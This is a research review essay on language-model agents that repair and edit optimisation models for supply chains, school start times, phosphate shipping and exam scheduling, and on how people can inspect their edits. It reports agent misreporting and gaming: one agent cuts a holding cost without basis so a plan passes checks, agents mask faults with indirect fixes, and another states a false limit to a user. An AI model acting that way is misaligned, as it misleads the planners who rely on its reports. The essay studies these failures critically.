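Results depended heavily on whether the IIS pointed to the damage. GPT-5.2 repaired 73% of the problems with an impossible stock balance, where the IIS identifies the faulty constraint, but 7% of those with inflated demand, where the IIS was misleading.

These results don't show that language models in general can't repair optimisation models. All 22 language models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trained models' training data contained the same kinds of damage as the test. The same three researchers also built *ORLoopBench*, a more general set of 5,362 linear and mixed-integer repair problems. On its linear problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored feasibility within five steps 92.4% of the time.

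An agent can have a high recovery rate and still diagnose faults poorly. *ORLoopBench* also measures the share of the constraints that actually conflict which the agent identified. Claude Sonnet 4 eventually reached "optimal" on every linear problem but identified only 50.1% of the conflicting constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached "optimal" on 84.2% of the problems and identified 19.2% of the constraints. The researchers call a repair "lucky" when it works even though the agent has not understood the cause. During training, they had to penalise edits to constraints outside the IIS, because without the penalty the agent often reached "optimal" through an indirect fix that masked the original fault.

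### One in four repairs, and one that passed

Ao and colleagues report that roughly one in four feasible repairs by the general models violates supply-chain theory, based on an average pass rate of 76.3% in phase 2. Three of the 22 models scored very badly in that phase because they didn't follow the required answer format. Without them, the pass rate is 86.7%, or closer to one failure in seven. Both rates were measured after the three rounds of correction, so the agents' initial repairs may have failed more often.

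A plan that passes can still depend on a bad edit. Ao and colleagues show one of their trained models working on a three-stage supply chain in which the retailer can order at most 20 units per period and average demand is 45. The agent relaxes the capacity limit by 50, and the solver returns "optimal" with a cost of 12,487. Nothing in the run indicates that the 50 was based on what the retailer can physically handle.

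Phase 2 then flags that the retailer stores 45 units at a holding cost of $8 each, while the warehouse stores only 12 at $3 each. The agent suggests that the $8 figure may be distorted and changes it to $3. The total cost falls to 11,832, and the plan passes all five checks.

The damage in this problem was to the capacity, so nothing suggests that the $8 was wrong. If $8 was the true cost, the agent made the plan look better by entering a false cost, and the 5% saving doesn't exist. The cost check is supposed to compare costs with the specification and should have caught this, but the printed run doesn't show why the change passed. A warehouse manager who saw the line "retailer's holding cost: $8 to $3" could have rejected it immediately.

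### What the planner needs to see

After a repair, the planner needs to know which conflict the agent found, which constraints it relaxed and by how much, and what other repairs it could have made.

Knowing the conflict lets her check whether the shortage is real. If she reads that plant 2 has a capacity of zero but knows that it reopened yesterday, the right repair is to correct the data, and no customer has to lose anything.

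The list of relaxed constraints, and the amount each was relaxed by, should come from comparing the original model with the final one, because a list of twenty attempted edits would be hard to read and a summary of the last edit would miss the others. In the worked example, the comparison has two lines: customer 2's order goes from 15 to 8, and customer 3's from 18 to 0. She can also see from the amounts whether the agent has loosened a limit slightly or effectively removed it.

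An agent that stops at the first feasible model never computes the alternatives, so they are the easiest part to leave out. Some systems produce them deliberately. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) generates a set of solutions that trade off different degrees of adjustment to the model. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026), which is about placing software services, has a language model list several ways to resolve each conflict, and the user picks one.

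Asking the planner to resolve each conflict separately would work badly for the two plants, because all three conflicts concern the same 20 units. Cutting every order to 10 resolves the conflict between each pair of customers but still leaves total demand at 30. It would be better to ask the planner once how to divide the 20 units among the three customers, and to offer extra capacity as another option.

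### Can the checks make the choice?

Ao and colleagues would object to involving a person in every repair. Experienced analysts already apply rules such as "don't hoard stock at the expensive end", and phase 2 turns these rules into tests that run every time, within seconds, and avoid the oversights of a tired reader. People can debate the rules once instead of judging each repair. The researchers argue that defining what counts as a sound plan is a better investment for a company than a larger language model.

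This is a good argument for faults that someone has anticipated, but a person first has to choose the thresholds and decide when each check applies. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with other priorities would need different checks. In their experiment, which checks applied depended on the kind of damage, because even correct repairs would have failed some of them. Their appendix lists at most three of the five checks for any kind of damage, and never lists the check on swings in orders. A company with a broken model doesn't know in advance what kind of damage it has.

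The checks also need the true value of anything the agent may change. Ao and colleagues warn about a repair that lets one stage order ten times its physical throughput, but none of the five checks compares the repaired capacity with the real capacity.

Every infeasible problem in their test set has a known correct repair because the researchers introduced the fault themselves. In a real shortage, no repair is known to be correct in advance, and the five checks would not show which customer should lose 25 units unless someone had ranked the customers.

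An agent could try to infer the ranking from what the user says. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested this on searches for cars that no car in the catalogue could satisfy. The agent had to drop the condition that mattered least to the customer, and the best method chose correctly 56% of the time. Larger language models may do better than the small ones tested, but car customers at least hint at what they care about in conversation, whereas a planner's message that plant 2 is shut contains no information about her customers.

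She can write the ranking down beforehand, for example that customer 3 always receives its full order and the others share what is left. The agent can then apply it in any week with a shortage, and she only has to confirm that the shortage is real.

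## School start times: free-form code against fixed tools

OptiGuide's language model writes new constraints as code, while OptiChat's mostly chooses from functions that experts wrote in advance. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) compared these approaches on one problem, choosing start times for ten San Francisco schools. With fixed tools, the agent found the best attainable timetable for 65.1% of its simulated users. The best code-writing agent did so for 54.8%, and it sometimes broke the optimisation model in ways the fixed tools prevent. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people need to inspect an agent's edits when designers restrict what it can do.

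### Ten schools and three start times

Every school must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district wants to limit the peak load, which is the number of students who start at the busiest time, because a higher peak requires more buses. It also wants to limit disruption, measured as the average number of minutes by which schools' start times change.

For each school q and time t, a variable x(q, t) equals 1 if the school starts at that time and 0 if it doesn't. Write L for the peak load and D for the average change. The model is then:

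- Minimise αL/100 + βD, where α and β are weights
- x(q, 7:50) + x(q, 8:40) + x(q, 9:30) = 1 for every school q
- L is at least the number of students starting at each of the three times

The middle line is the assignment constraint, which gives every school exactly one start time. The student numbers below include only students who rely on district transport.

| No. | School | Students | Current start | Default timetable |
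|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muir | 242 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| 2 | Ortega | 399 | 9:20 | 9:30 |
| 3 | McCoppin | 225 | 9:20 | 9:30 |
| 4 | Transition Training Center | 5 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| 5 | Balboa High | 1,226 | 8:15 | 8:40 |
| 6 | Galileo High | 1,851 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| 7 | Everett Middle | 709 | 8:00 | 7:50 |
| 8 | Lick Middle | 466 | 8:30 | 8:40 |
| 9 | Cobb Elementary | 136 | 8:40 | 8:40 |
| 10 | Lawton | 598 | 9:30 | 9:30 |

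In the default timetable, 2,565 students start at 7:50 and the average change is 8.5 minutes.

### Four agents and 436 simulated users

The users were language models playing parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each had a private score that depended on its own school's start time, the peak load and the average change. For example, one simulated parent at Ortega gained 0.252 if the school started at 7:50 and half that if it started at 8:40. The parent's score rose by another 0.416 if the average change was at most 11.5 minutes, and by 0.332 if the peak was below 2,500 students. No timetable meets all three conditions, and the highest attainable score was 0.748, with Ortega starting at 9:30.

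The users had to express these preferences in ordinary language. Drossman and colleagues created 109 sets of preferences and, for each set, had one user speak vaguely and another precisely. They also varied the feedback users received after seeing a timetable. Some learned only whether it was the best attainable, while others learned which of their preferences it met. This makes 109 × 2 × 2 = 436 users. A conversation succeeded if it reached the user's best attainable score.

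There were four agent designs:

- **Python, no prompt.** A general chatbot with no description of the problem writes its own Python code and reads the raw values of the variables.
- **Julia, with a prompt.** The prompt describes the district and the base model. The agent writes the variables, constraints and objective in Julia, another programming language, and a fixed program loads the data and runs the solver.
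- **Julia, with formatted output.** The program also turns the solver's values into a readable timetable before the agent sees them.
- **Fixed tools.** The agent keeps the prompt and the formatted output but can't write code. It can fix or forbid a start time for a school, change a weight, put an upper limit on the peak load or the average change, and remove an earlier constraint.

With GPT-4.1 as the language model, the results were:

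| Agent | Success rate | Average share of best attainable score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no prompt | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Julia, with a prompt | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Julia, with formatted output | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| Fixed tools | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The largest gain, 18.8 percentage points, came when the researchers added the prompt, changed the programming language and automated the solver run at once. Fixed tools added 10.3 points to the best code-writing agent's score. They hardly helped with vague users who learned only whether a timetable was the best attainable. The agent with tools succeeded with 48 of these 109 users and the code-writing agent with 46. The difficulty was probably working out what these users wanted, which a safer way of editing the model doesn't solve.

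Drossman and colleagues later repeated the comparison between the weakest and strongest designs with GPT-5. The agent with tools succeeded in 63.3% of conversations and the Python agent in 44.7%, so the gap fell from 33.7 points to 18.6. They did not repeat the Julia designs, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the tools rather than the prompt. Newer language models may have narrowed the gap further, but the researchers had designed the prompt and tools for GPT-4.1, and redesigning them for GPT-5 might have widened it.

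The experiment covered 3,488 conversations with eight agents (the four designs, some with several language models). Every conversation concerned the same ten schools, which have only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables. The Python agent often tried timetables one by one instead of formulating an optimisation model. That works fairly well for ten schools but would not work for hundreds, so fixed tools may have a larger advantage on real problems.

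### A school without a start time

In one conversation, the simulated principal of Everett asks the Julia agent with formatted output to spread students out more and to show what happens if Everett starts at 9:30. The agent replies that it has moved Everett's start time and greatly increased the weight on spreading students out. It adds in brackets that this reduces the penalty for crowding. A lower penalty would have the opposite effect, and only the code would show which change the agent made.

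The agent then suggests leaving some schools without a start time "to illustrate just how tight things are", and the principal agrees. The agent picks McCoppin, which nobody has mentioned, and changes its assignment constraint from "= 1" to "≤ 1", so the solver may give McCoppin no start time. It also rewrites the average change to divide by the number of schools that still have a start time. That count depends on the solver's choices, so the model is no longer linear.

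Suppose Everett starts at 9:30 and every other school keeps its default time. The busiest time is then 9:30, with 2,173 students. If McCoppin's 225 students are left out, the peak falls to 1,948, an apparent improvement that no timetable with all ten schools could achieve. The ten schools have 5,857 students, so at least 1,953 must start at the busiest of the three times. Someone could also catch the omission by counting the schools in the timetable.

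The agent makes another mistake in the same conversation. Julia indexes from one, and the agent correctly refers to McCoppin as school 3, but it counts from zero for Everett. Everett is number 7 in the table, so the agent writes 6, which is Galileo High. The constraint meant for Everett, a middle school with 709 students, would instead apply to Galileo, the largest school on the list. The code runs without an error because school 6 exists.

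Silent errors seem to be a general weakness of agents that write code. *RubricRefine* (2026), which proposes a way to check such code before it runs, describes them as a more common failure for these agents than badly formatted requests.

Drossman and colleagues argue that the principal has no way to detect the error. This is fair for the wrong school number, which she could find only by reading the code. But the agent wrote in plain English that some schools might have no start time, and a comment above the new constraint named McCoppin as the exception. A real principal might have questioned this. The simulated principal's private score didn't account for whether other schools had a start time, so its consent is weak evidence of what people would overlook. The researchers call such formulation errors a consistent pattern among the code-writing agents but don't report how often they occurred.

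### A correct timetable that the agent misreads

An agent can also misread the solver's raw output, which for the ten schools is a list of 30 zeros and ones. If the list contains x(3, 2) = 1, McCoppin starts at 8:40. An agent that counts from zero would take the same entry to mean that the Transition Training Center starts at 9:30.

Drossman and colleagues found that agents given raw values occasionally presented a plausible timetable that the solver had not produced. The user then comments on the false timetable, and the agent edits the model to fix a problem that may not exist. Reading the edit would not reveal the original mistake, because the edit and the solver's solution are both correct. A program could catch the mistake by adding up the students in the presented timetable and comparing the peak with the solver's figure, but it would miss mistakes that leave the peak unchanged.

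A short script prevents the misreading by converting the variables in the output into lines such as "Everett MS: 8:40 AM", which are all the agent receives. The success rate rose by only 4.6 points, but that gain may understate the benefit. The simulated users scored whichever timetable the agent showed them, so a conversation could count as a success even if the timetable was false.

The script guarantees only what the agent receives. The agent then writes out the timetable again in its reply and could make a mistake there. It would be safer for the program to copy the timetable directly to the user's screen, as with OptiGuide's shipments.

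More recent language models also misuse correct results. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. The simulator writes a standard report, and an agent can also request a second file that gives the same result with more digits. When the researchers saved the report to a file instead of pasting it into the conversation, GPT-5.2 didn't open it in 60.3% of runs, usually answering from the file it had requested. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut the longer number off at 2.750 and chose the wrong option.

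Zhang and colleagues then resumed the same finished simulations, delivering the report in each of the two ways. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 9.4 points lower when it had to open the report itself, so the loss can't come from the calculation. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report did. With the second instruction, agents that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99% of the time. The answer options often differed only in the last digit, and a mistake that small would rarely matter to a school district. An optimisation agent's trace should therefore record which output the agent read as well as what the solver produced.

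### The case for restriction

Drossman and colleagues had the agent with fixed tools talk to the same simulated principal, who wants Everett to start at 9:30 with less disruption elsewhere. None of the agent's tools can leave out a school. The agent reports that the average change can't go below 16 minutes and suggests a looser limit, an earlier start for Everett, or protecting particular schools from disruption. The claim about 16 minutes is correct, because Everett would move by 90 minutes and the other nine schools by at least 75 minutes in total, so the lowest possible average is 16.5 minutes.

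The tools also take school names as input, so the agent can't confuse school 6 with school 7. An expert can review the four functions once for all later conversations. Free-form code needs a new review after every edit, often from a user who has never seen a constraint. On this view, showing her the edit achieves little, and it is better to give the agent a set of edits that can't break the model.

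This argument is convincing for the structure of the model, as long as the functions work as intended. The removal tool accepts the name of a constraint, and the agent's prompt includes the name of the assignment constraint, so the function has to refuse to remove that one. Other tools have side effects that save the agent some work but can cancel something the user asked for earlier. Fixing a school's start time removes any conflicting constraint on that school, and a new limit on the peak load replaces the old one. Each tool returns a summary of the current model. If the user could see this summary, she could notice that an earlier limit was gone.

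### Valid edits that don't answer the question

A valid edit can still be the wrong one, as with OptiChat's logic errors. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly chooses a money-transfer tool but fills in details that don't match the request.

It also happens in the conversation that Drossman and colleagues publish as a typical high-quality example. The agent with fixed tools has moved Ortega to 8:40, and the simulated parent asks whether the peak could come down if other schools changed a little more. The agent tries limits of 16 and 20 minutes on the average change. Both limits give a peak of 2,560 students and an average change of 14.5 minutes, and the agent tells her that more flexibility doesn't reduce the peak further.

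That is false. If Everett moves to 9:30 and the other eight schools keep their default times, the peak is 2,227 students and the average change is 19.5 minutes, within the 20-minute limit.

The likely explanation is that a higher limit allows more disruption, but the solver still minimises a weighted sum of the two goals. With equal weights, the agent's timetable scores 25.6 + 14.5 = 40.1 and the alternative scores 22.27 + 19.5, or about 41.8, so the solver chooses the agent's. To find out how low the peak could go, the agent should have given the peak more weight, which it had a tool to do. A transport planner who saw the new limit next to the weights might have noticed the mistake, but a parent probably wouldn't have.

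The conversation still ended with the best attainable timetable for this parent, so it counts as a success. The success rate doesn't reflect a false statement made along the way, even though a real parent might have given up after hearing it.

The experiment also does not test whether visible edits help. Drossman and colleagues prompted the agent with fixed tools to report every change it made to the model, but they had no comparison group in which the same agent did not report its changes, or in which users saw the tool calls directly.

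### Requests that the tools can't express

Suppose a family with children at Everett and Lawton asks for both schools to start at the same time. In code, this takes one short constraint for each start time, x(Everett, t) = x(Lawton, t). The four tools can't express this, so an agent using them can only fix both schools at a time it chooses, which is stricter than the family's request. If it chooses 8:40 and the other schools keep their default times, the peak is 3,135 students. If it chooses 9:30, the peak is 2,173. The average change is 16.5 minutes in both cases. A careful agent would try all three times and compare them, but this becomes impractical when there are many such requests.

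The experiment contained no requests like this. The simulated users cared about their own school's start time, the peak load and the average change, which are exactly what the tools control. The code-writing agents therefore took on the risks of free-form code with little chance to benefit from its flexibility.

Real requests are more varied. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (*I Want It That Way*, 2023) collected meeting preferences from 64 employees of a technology company, including some that depended on school pick-up times or free meeting rooms. Their scheduling assistant, MeetMate, first uses a language model to check whether the system has the information to handle a request. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time. Today's models may well do better, but a mistake is harder for the user to notice when the agent wrongly accepts a request. It may make a valid edit that means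 something else, and she will see a timetable that appears to include her request. If it wrongly refuses, she at least knows that her request has had no effect.

Designers can add a tool for each new kind of request, but an expert has to review each one. They can also make the tools more general. A tool that adds any linear constraint would handle the family's request, but it could also add a constraint that nobody wanted, so people would again need to check what it added. Saving each change as a patch is one way to make that check easier.

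## ReOpt-LLM: model changes written as a list of named edits

The fixed tools in the school experiment couldn't express a request for two schools to start at the same time. Free-form code could, but it also let the agent break the model in ways few users would notice. ReOpt-LLM, which Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, is a compromise. Its language model can change almost any part of an optimisation model and add new kinds of constraint, but it has to write each change as a patch, which ordinary software then applies.

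### From a request to a patch

Before anyone makes a request, ReOpt-LLM needs a structured description of the optimisation model. For the two-plant example, the description lists one family of variables (the six shipments, named "flows"), two families of constraints (supply and demand), one objective component (transport cost) and three tables of data (supply, demand and costs). Each item has a short description and tags, which help the language model find the parts that a request concerns.

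A patch has four fields: the operation, the target (a part of the model), the scope (which entries of it) and the update (the new value). In simplified notation, the truck shortage on the route from plant 2 to customer 2 becomes:

```
operation: UPDATE_BOUND
target:    flows
scope:     (P2, C2)
update:    upper bound = 5
```

ReOpt-LLM has 13 operations. Six change something that already exists: a data value, the limit on a variable, the left or right side of a constraint, a cost in the objective, or the weight of one goal. Three change many entries at once by matching a pattern against their names. The other four add a family of variables, add or remove a family of constraints, or add an objective component. If a request is relative, the patch can hold the difference rather than the new value. For example, when customer 3 orders 10 units on top of its usual 18, the patch contains +10, so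 the language model doesn't have to calculate 28.

The planner, a single call to the language model, produces a summary of the edit and one or more candidate sets of patches. It is instructed to return an empty list, rather than guess, if it can't write a valid patch. A fixed routine then converts names and indices to the form used in the optimisation model ("Plant 1" becomes P1) and sometimes replaces an operation with an equivalent one. The strategy selector, a second call to the language model, selects how to solve the new optimisation model, for example by starting from the old plan or by using solver settings tuned in advance.

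The validator applies the patches to a copy of the model and runs the solver. If anything fails, the planner receives the error and tries once more. If that also fails, ReOpt-LLM keeps the old model and the old plan, so a failed edit doesn't stay in the model as it can in OptiRepair.

The retry is a drawback when the requested change itself makes the model infeasible. For example, if shutting plant 2 for a week leaves no feasible solution, ReOpt-LLM rejects the correct patch and asks the planner for another. It instructs the planner to preserve the user's intent, but only a patch that departs from the request, such as one that also cuts an order, can succeed. The user therefore needs to see the rejected patch and why it was rejected.

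### What a reviewer can check before the solver runs

The patch for the truck shortage is easy to compare with the request. It sets the upper limit on the right route to 5 and leaves demand unchanged. Each mistake from the first section would produce a different patch. A cap on the wrong route would have the scope (P2, C1), a cut in customer 2's order would have "demand" as its target, and an edit that closed the route would have a limit of 0. A reviewer can catch all of these without waiting for a solution or reading any code.

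Objective values are much less reliable for this purpose. *ORSMT* (2026) presents a method for proving whether two optimisation models are equivalent. In a test on 12,831 edited models, the method proved that 10,781 of the edits had changed the model. Comparing the best objective value before and after the edit missed 43.8% of these changes, and 53.5% of those that deleted a constraint.

A patch that sets customer 2's demand to 5 doesn't contain the old value, so a reviewer who has forgotten that the customer ordered 15 can't see how large the cut is. The software could look up the old figure and show "15 → 5". It should also show the patch after the fixed routine has rewritten it, since the solver receives that version.

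Ye and colleagues intend users to review patches, but their published procedure goes straight from the planner to the solver without a step for human approval. They show that the patches are readable, but because their experiments ran without users, they don't test whether anyone reads them.

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) describes a tool that edits the settings files of Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. A language model names the setting and its new value, and about 150 lines of fixed code make the replacement in the file. The tool first returns a preview of the exact change with a single-use token. The token is then used to open a request that a human must approve, because no part of the program can approve it. An optimisation agent could likewise require the planner to confirm the patch before the solver starts.

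Software can also do part of the review. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that attaches a contract to each local edit. The contract lists what the edit may change, what it must preserve and what effect it should have. In one example, the original problem requires 5B ≥ 2A but the generated model has 5B ≤ 2A. The contract lets the system reverse the inequality and protects the coefficients, the profits and the other constraints. For the truck shortage, a contract could allow a new limit on one route and protect every customer's demand. The software would then reject the cut in customer 2's order before anyone saw it.

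Wu and colleagues tested the contracts on 801 models that DeepSeek V4 Flash had written, of which 44.8% initially gave the correct result. The full repair system raised this to 64.9%. When they replaced the contracts with ordinary rewriting and left everything else in place, the figure rose only to 57.8%, and repairs broke 1.1% of the models that had been correct, compared with 0.6% under the full system. The contracts helped, but a fixed program compiles them from a language model's diagnosis, so a diagnosis with the wrong route produces a contract that permits an edit to that route.

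### Phosphate shipments and final exams

Ye and colleagues tested ReOpt-LLM on two applications. The first is a model of production, storage and ship loading at Jorf in Morocco, where OCP Group runs one of the world's largest sites for processing and exporting phosphate. They used five monthly versions of the model, with 489,299 variables on average and almost 950,000 in the largest. They tested six kinds of request on each version, such as raising the demand of shipment 13297 by 1,500 tonnes or running the conveyors to one quay at 80% of capacity, which gave 30 cases for each language model and method. They limited the solver to five minutes per case.

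The second application schedules final exams at Cornell University. Other software has already grouped the exams into blocks, and the model assigns the blocks to time slots, avoiding where possible problems such as three exams in a day for the same student. The five test versions are synthetic but calibrated to Cornell's data. Each has about 700,000 yes-or-no variables, and the solver had a one-hour time limit. The requests included reserving an evening slot and limiting one day to 4,000 students.

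In both applications, Ye and colleagues compared patches with an agent that edited code directly. A run counted as a final success if the edit matched a reference edit and the solver found a plan that met the request, with one retry allowed.

| Language model | Phosphate, patches | Phosphate, code | Exams, patches | Exams, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.7% | 0% | 63.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 26.7% |
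| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

The phosphate figures for patches come from the main results table, which also shows that 100% of the patches matched the reference edit. But in the text, Ye and colleagues give final success rates of 96.7%, 93.3% and 93.3% for the three language models. Their table of failures lists one wrong edit for GPT-4.1 mini and two each for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which would give the same percentages. These differences amount to one or two runs out of 30 for each model and don't affect the comparison with code, but they leave it unclear whether any patch contained the wrong edit.

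In the exam results, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the wrong edit in 11 of 30 cases and GPT-4.1 in five. All 16 wrong patches had a valid format, and the solver returned a plan for each. These are silent formulation errors, although a person could read the patches that contain them. The paper's validator doesn't separately check whether a patch matches what the user meant. Ye and colleagues could identify the errors because they had reference edits, which a registrar with a new request would not have.

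GPT-5 made no such errors on the exam requests, and current language models may be at least as good. But the researchers had prepared the planner for these requests. Its instructions for the exam model specify which operation and names to use for reserving a slot, scheduling large exams early, changing the number of students two blocks share, and limiting the students on one day. The 100% result therefore shows that GPT-5 could write the correct edit when an expert had anticipated the type of request. It is weaker evidence about requests nobody had planned for, where a flexible patch language would be most useful.

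### Was the code-writing agent tested on equal terms?

The two methods used the same language models and validator, and each was allowed one retry. The code-writing agent worked through Aider, an open-source programming assistant. Ye and colleagues say the protocols differed only in the form of the edit, which was either a patch or a change to the code.

For the phosphate model, the agents' published instructions also differ in how much they explain about the model. The planner received a description of the model that included its conventions for naming variables and constraints and for encoding dates. It needed these conventions because the model was available only as a compiled file, whose names end in codes that vary between versions. The code-writing agent had to edit a small program that modified the same file, but its published instructions tell it to match the actual names without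 explaining the conventions.

The scoring is also unclear. Ye and colleagues write that they compared patches with reference edits but assessed code by whether the run finished with a feasible plan, the number of shipments served, the solution time and the optimality gap. Yet the main table lists 0% correct edits for the code-writing agent, and they don't explain how they compared code with a reference patch. A strict comparison could reject code that had the right effect but was written differently.

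The solver returned a plan in 81 of the agent's 90 phosphate runs, and the researchers judged that every plan solved the wrong problem. They may be right, but three language models all scored zero on requests as simple as raising one shipment's demand, so something in the set-up may also have prevented correct edits from working or being counted. With GPT-5, the same kind of agent made the correct edit in 36.7% of the exam cases.

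In an early run by Davineni, for example, an output length limit cut off a language model that had to rewrite an entire settings file, and its accuracy appeared to be 2.4%. With a higher limit it was 97.6%. Davineni's own comparison isn't quite equal either, because the fixed code received the correct setting and value, while the language models had to work from a description in words. The fixed code's perfect score over 415 runs shows that it applies a known change reliably.

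The exam results are better evidence for patches. In those tests, the code-writing agent also received specific advice on most kinds of request, such as which existing setting to use for large exams, and its score improved with better language models, as expected. Patches were still 66.7 points ahead with GPT-5. All three language models date from 2025, and programming assistants have improved a lot since then, so the gap may now be smaller. Patches would still have the other advantage that a reviewer reads four fields instead of a program.

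### When the patch is readable but incomplete

One of Ye and colleagues' worked examples starts with the message that plant 1 needs urgent maintenance for two days and can't ship anything. The planner's summary mentions the maintenance, but the patch only sets plant 1's supply to zero. The small optimisation model has a single period, so it can't represent how long the maintenance lasts.

If that period is a week and the plant produces evenly, two lost days leave it with about 14 of its 20 units. Customer 1 needs only 12, so the original plan would still work at a cost of 162. The patch moves everything to plant 2 and raises the cost to 174. A reviewer who reads only the summary will probably approve the change, because the summary repeats the request. A reviewer who reads the patch also needs to know what period the model covers to spot the problem.

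The missing duration could also cause trouble later. ReOpt-LLM carries an accepted patch over to the next request, so someone has to remember to write a second patch restoring plant 1's supply when the maintenance ends. An expiry date field would solve this, and the software could warn users about temporary changes still in force.

Some patches are hard to judge without knowing how the model stores its data. The exam model has two entries for the number of students who take exams in both block 4 and block 9, one at (4, 9) and one at (9, 4). If 120 more students take exams in both blocks, the planner has to update both entries. A registrar who didn't know this would think a patch to (4, 9) alone was complete.

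For the phosphate model, the planner could use only the three operations that match patterns in names. The patch is short, but how much of the model it changes depends on the pattern. A pattern for quay 1 could also match quay 10 if the site had one, and a misspelt pattern might match nothing, like the loop over "Supplier 1" in OptiGuide. The software should therefore list, or at least count, the constraints and variables that a pattern matches before the solver runs.

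Ambiguous requests are another problem, because the planner may propose several candidate sets of patches. ReOpt-LLM solves each one and keeps the set with the lowest objective value among those that satisfy the request. Suppose a user writes that customer 3 needs 10 units this week. This could mean 10 in total, which lowers the cost from 162 to 138, or 10 on top of the usual 18, which raises it to 192. If the planner proposes both and the validator cannot determine which one the user meant, ReOpt-LLM keeps the cheaper plan. Lower demand never costs more, so this rule always favours the smaller order, and customer 3 may end up 18 units short.

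The planner proposed one candidate in each published example, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often it proposed more. When it proposes several, the user should see the rejected interpretations and their costs. Asking the user "10 in total, or 10 more?" would settle the matter before the solver runs.

### Seven shipments out of 58

In one phosphate run, GPT-4.1 mini had to raise the demand of a single shipment. The time limit expired, and the plan served 7 of 58 shipments. Ye and colleagues say in their results that the patch was correct and blame the time limit, but in their failure analysis they describe the same case as an invalid patch.

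Two other figures make the first explanation doubtful. The optimality gap was only 3.65%, so little improvement was possible in the model that the solver received. When the request combined a demand increase with a delay in the same month, the solver took 18 seconds to find a plan that served all 58 shipments. If the patch was correct, it is hard to see why the simpler request would leave 51 shipments unserved. The pattern may have changed more than one shipment. The published figures don't settle the question, because the gap refers to the model's internal objective and not to the number of shipments, but a list of what the pattern matched would probably settle it.

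A planner who looked only at the gap would have thought this plan was nearly optimal. The failure is obvious from the number of shipments served, so here a simple check on the plan is more useful than reading the patch.

Correct patches can also lead to poor plans. A request to run a production unit for 12 hours instead of 24 counts as a success even though the plan left nine of 58 shipments unserved and the gap was 26%. With GPT-4.1 mini, ReOpt-LLM served 95.65% of shipments on average. When Ye and colleagues removed the strategy selector, the average fell to 86.57% and the solver took twice as long. For the exams, one correct edit produced a schedule with a penalty of 7,756 in an hour, while the researchers' reference run found one with 5,938 in the same time. The trace therefore has to include the solution strategy, the time limit and the gap as well as the patch.

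### Rebuilding the model later

A patch records a change, so an auditor who wants to reproduce an old result also needs the model that was changed. *ORPilot* describes one way to store that model. After ORPilot builds and solves a model, it can write an intermediate representation, a structured file that lists the sets, data sources, variables, objective and constraints. Each field has a declared type, so software can reject a malformed file. A compiler turns the file into code for any of five solvers or modelling tools without calling a language model. The same file always gives the same code, even if the language model that wrote the file is no longer available.

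The first time ORPilot solves a model, a language model writes solver code and the solver runs it. A language model then writes the representation in this file, with the solver code as part of its input. The developer chose this order because representations written from the problem description alone were unreliable. People who inspect the file would therefore see a translation of the model that produced the answer.

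The developer tested the translation on three large problems, one with 9.7 million variables. In each case, the compiled file gave the same solution as the original code. This is good evidence that the file can reproduce the result. It doesn't show that the two models are identical, because the file could be missing a constraint that doesn't affect the solution for the current data. It also doesn't show that the original code matched the request, because if the code leaves out a constraint, a faithful translation will too. According to the paper, ORPilot has no check for models that solve but are wrong, and most of its failures on three sets of test problems were of this kind.

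*IR2Solve* (2026) reverses the order. A language model writes the structured representation first, software verifies it, and a fixed compiler builds the solver's model from it. Because the answer comes from that representation, anyone can trace a constraint in the solver back to an entry in it. The paper makes clear that the representation may still describe the wrong problem.

ORPilot's developer also proposes an agent that would answer what-if questions by editing the stored file, such as by adding a rule that no supplier provides more than 40% of purchases. Nobody has built this agent yet, but ReOpt-LLM's patches make similar edits. A company could store the validated model once, followed by every accepted patch in order. An auditor could then rebuild the model as it stood in any week by applying the patches accepted by then, without using a language model.

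She would need the old data as well. ORPilot's file refers to separate data tables instead of containing the numbers, so if someone has overwritten last month's demand table, the file will produce this month's model. Even with the right data, a solver that stops at a time limit can return a different plan on a different machine, so the company has to save the plan if it wants to know which shipments it approved.

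## Automatic checks for models that solve but are wrong

Ye and colleagues could identify ReOpt-LLM's 16 wrong exam patches only because they had prepared the correct edits in advance. Several groups have built software that looks for silent formulation errors without needing the correct answer. If such software worked well enough, a planner would not need to read model edits.

### How often an "optimal" result is wrong

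In *NLData2Opt* (2026), a set of test problems in which language models build optimisation models from text and data, the number of programs that give the correct objective value is consistently lower than the number that compile. This indicates that many of the programs run but solve the wrong problem because they contain modelling errors.

The gap between finding a feasible solution and getting the correct objective value can be very wide when a problem combines many rules. Lian and colleagues wrote 190 problems about a retailer that orders perishable products for several warehouses. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced code with a feasible solution for 91.1% of them but the correct objective value for only one (0.5%). One typical rule is that premium stock may replace basic stock but not the reverse. In pilot tests, four leading language models reversed this rule about 35% of the time, an error that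 doesn't stop the solver from finding an optimum.

These figures probably overstate the risk for an agent that edits an existing model. They come from tests of writing a whole model from a description, and a one-line edit leaves less room for mistakes. For example, GPT-5 wrote no wrong patches for the 30 exam requests.

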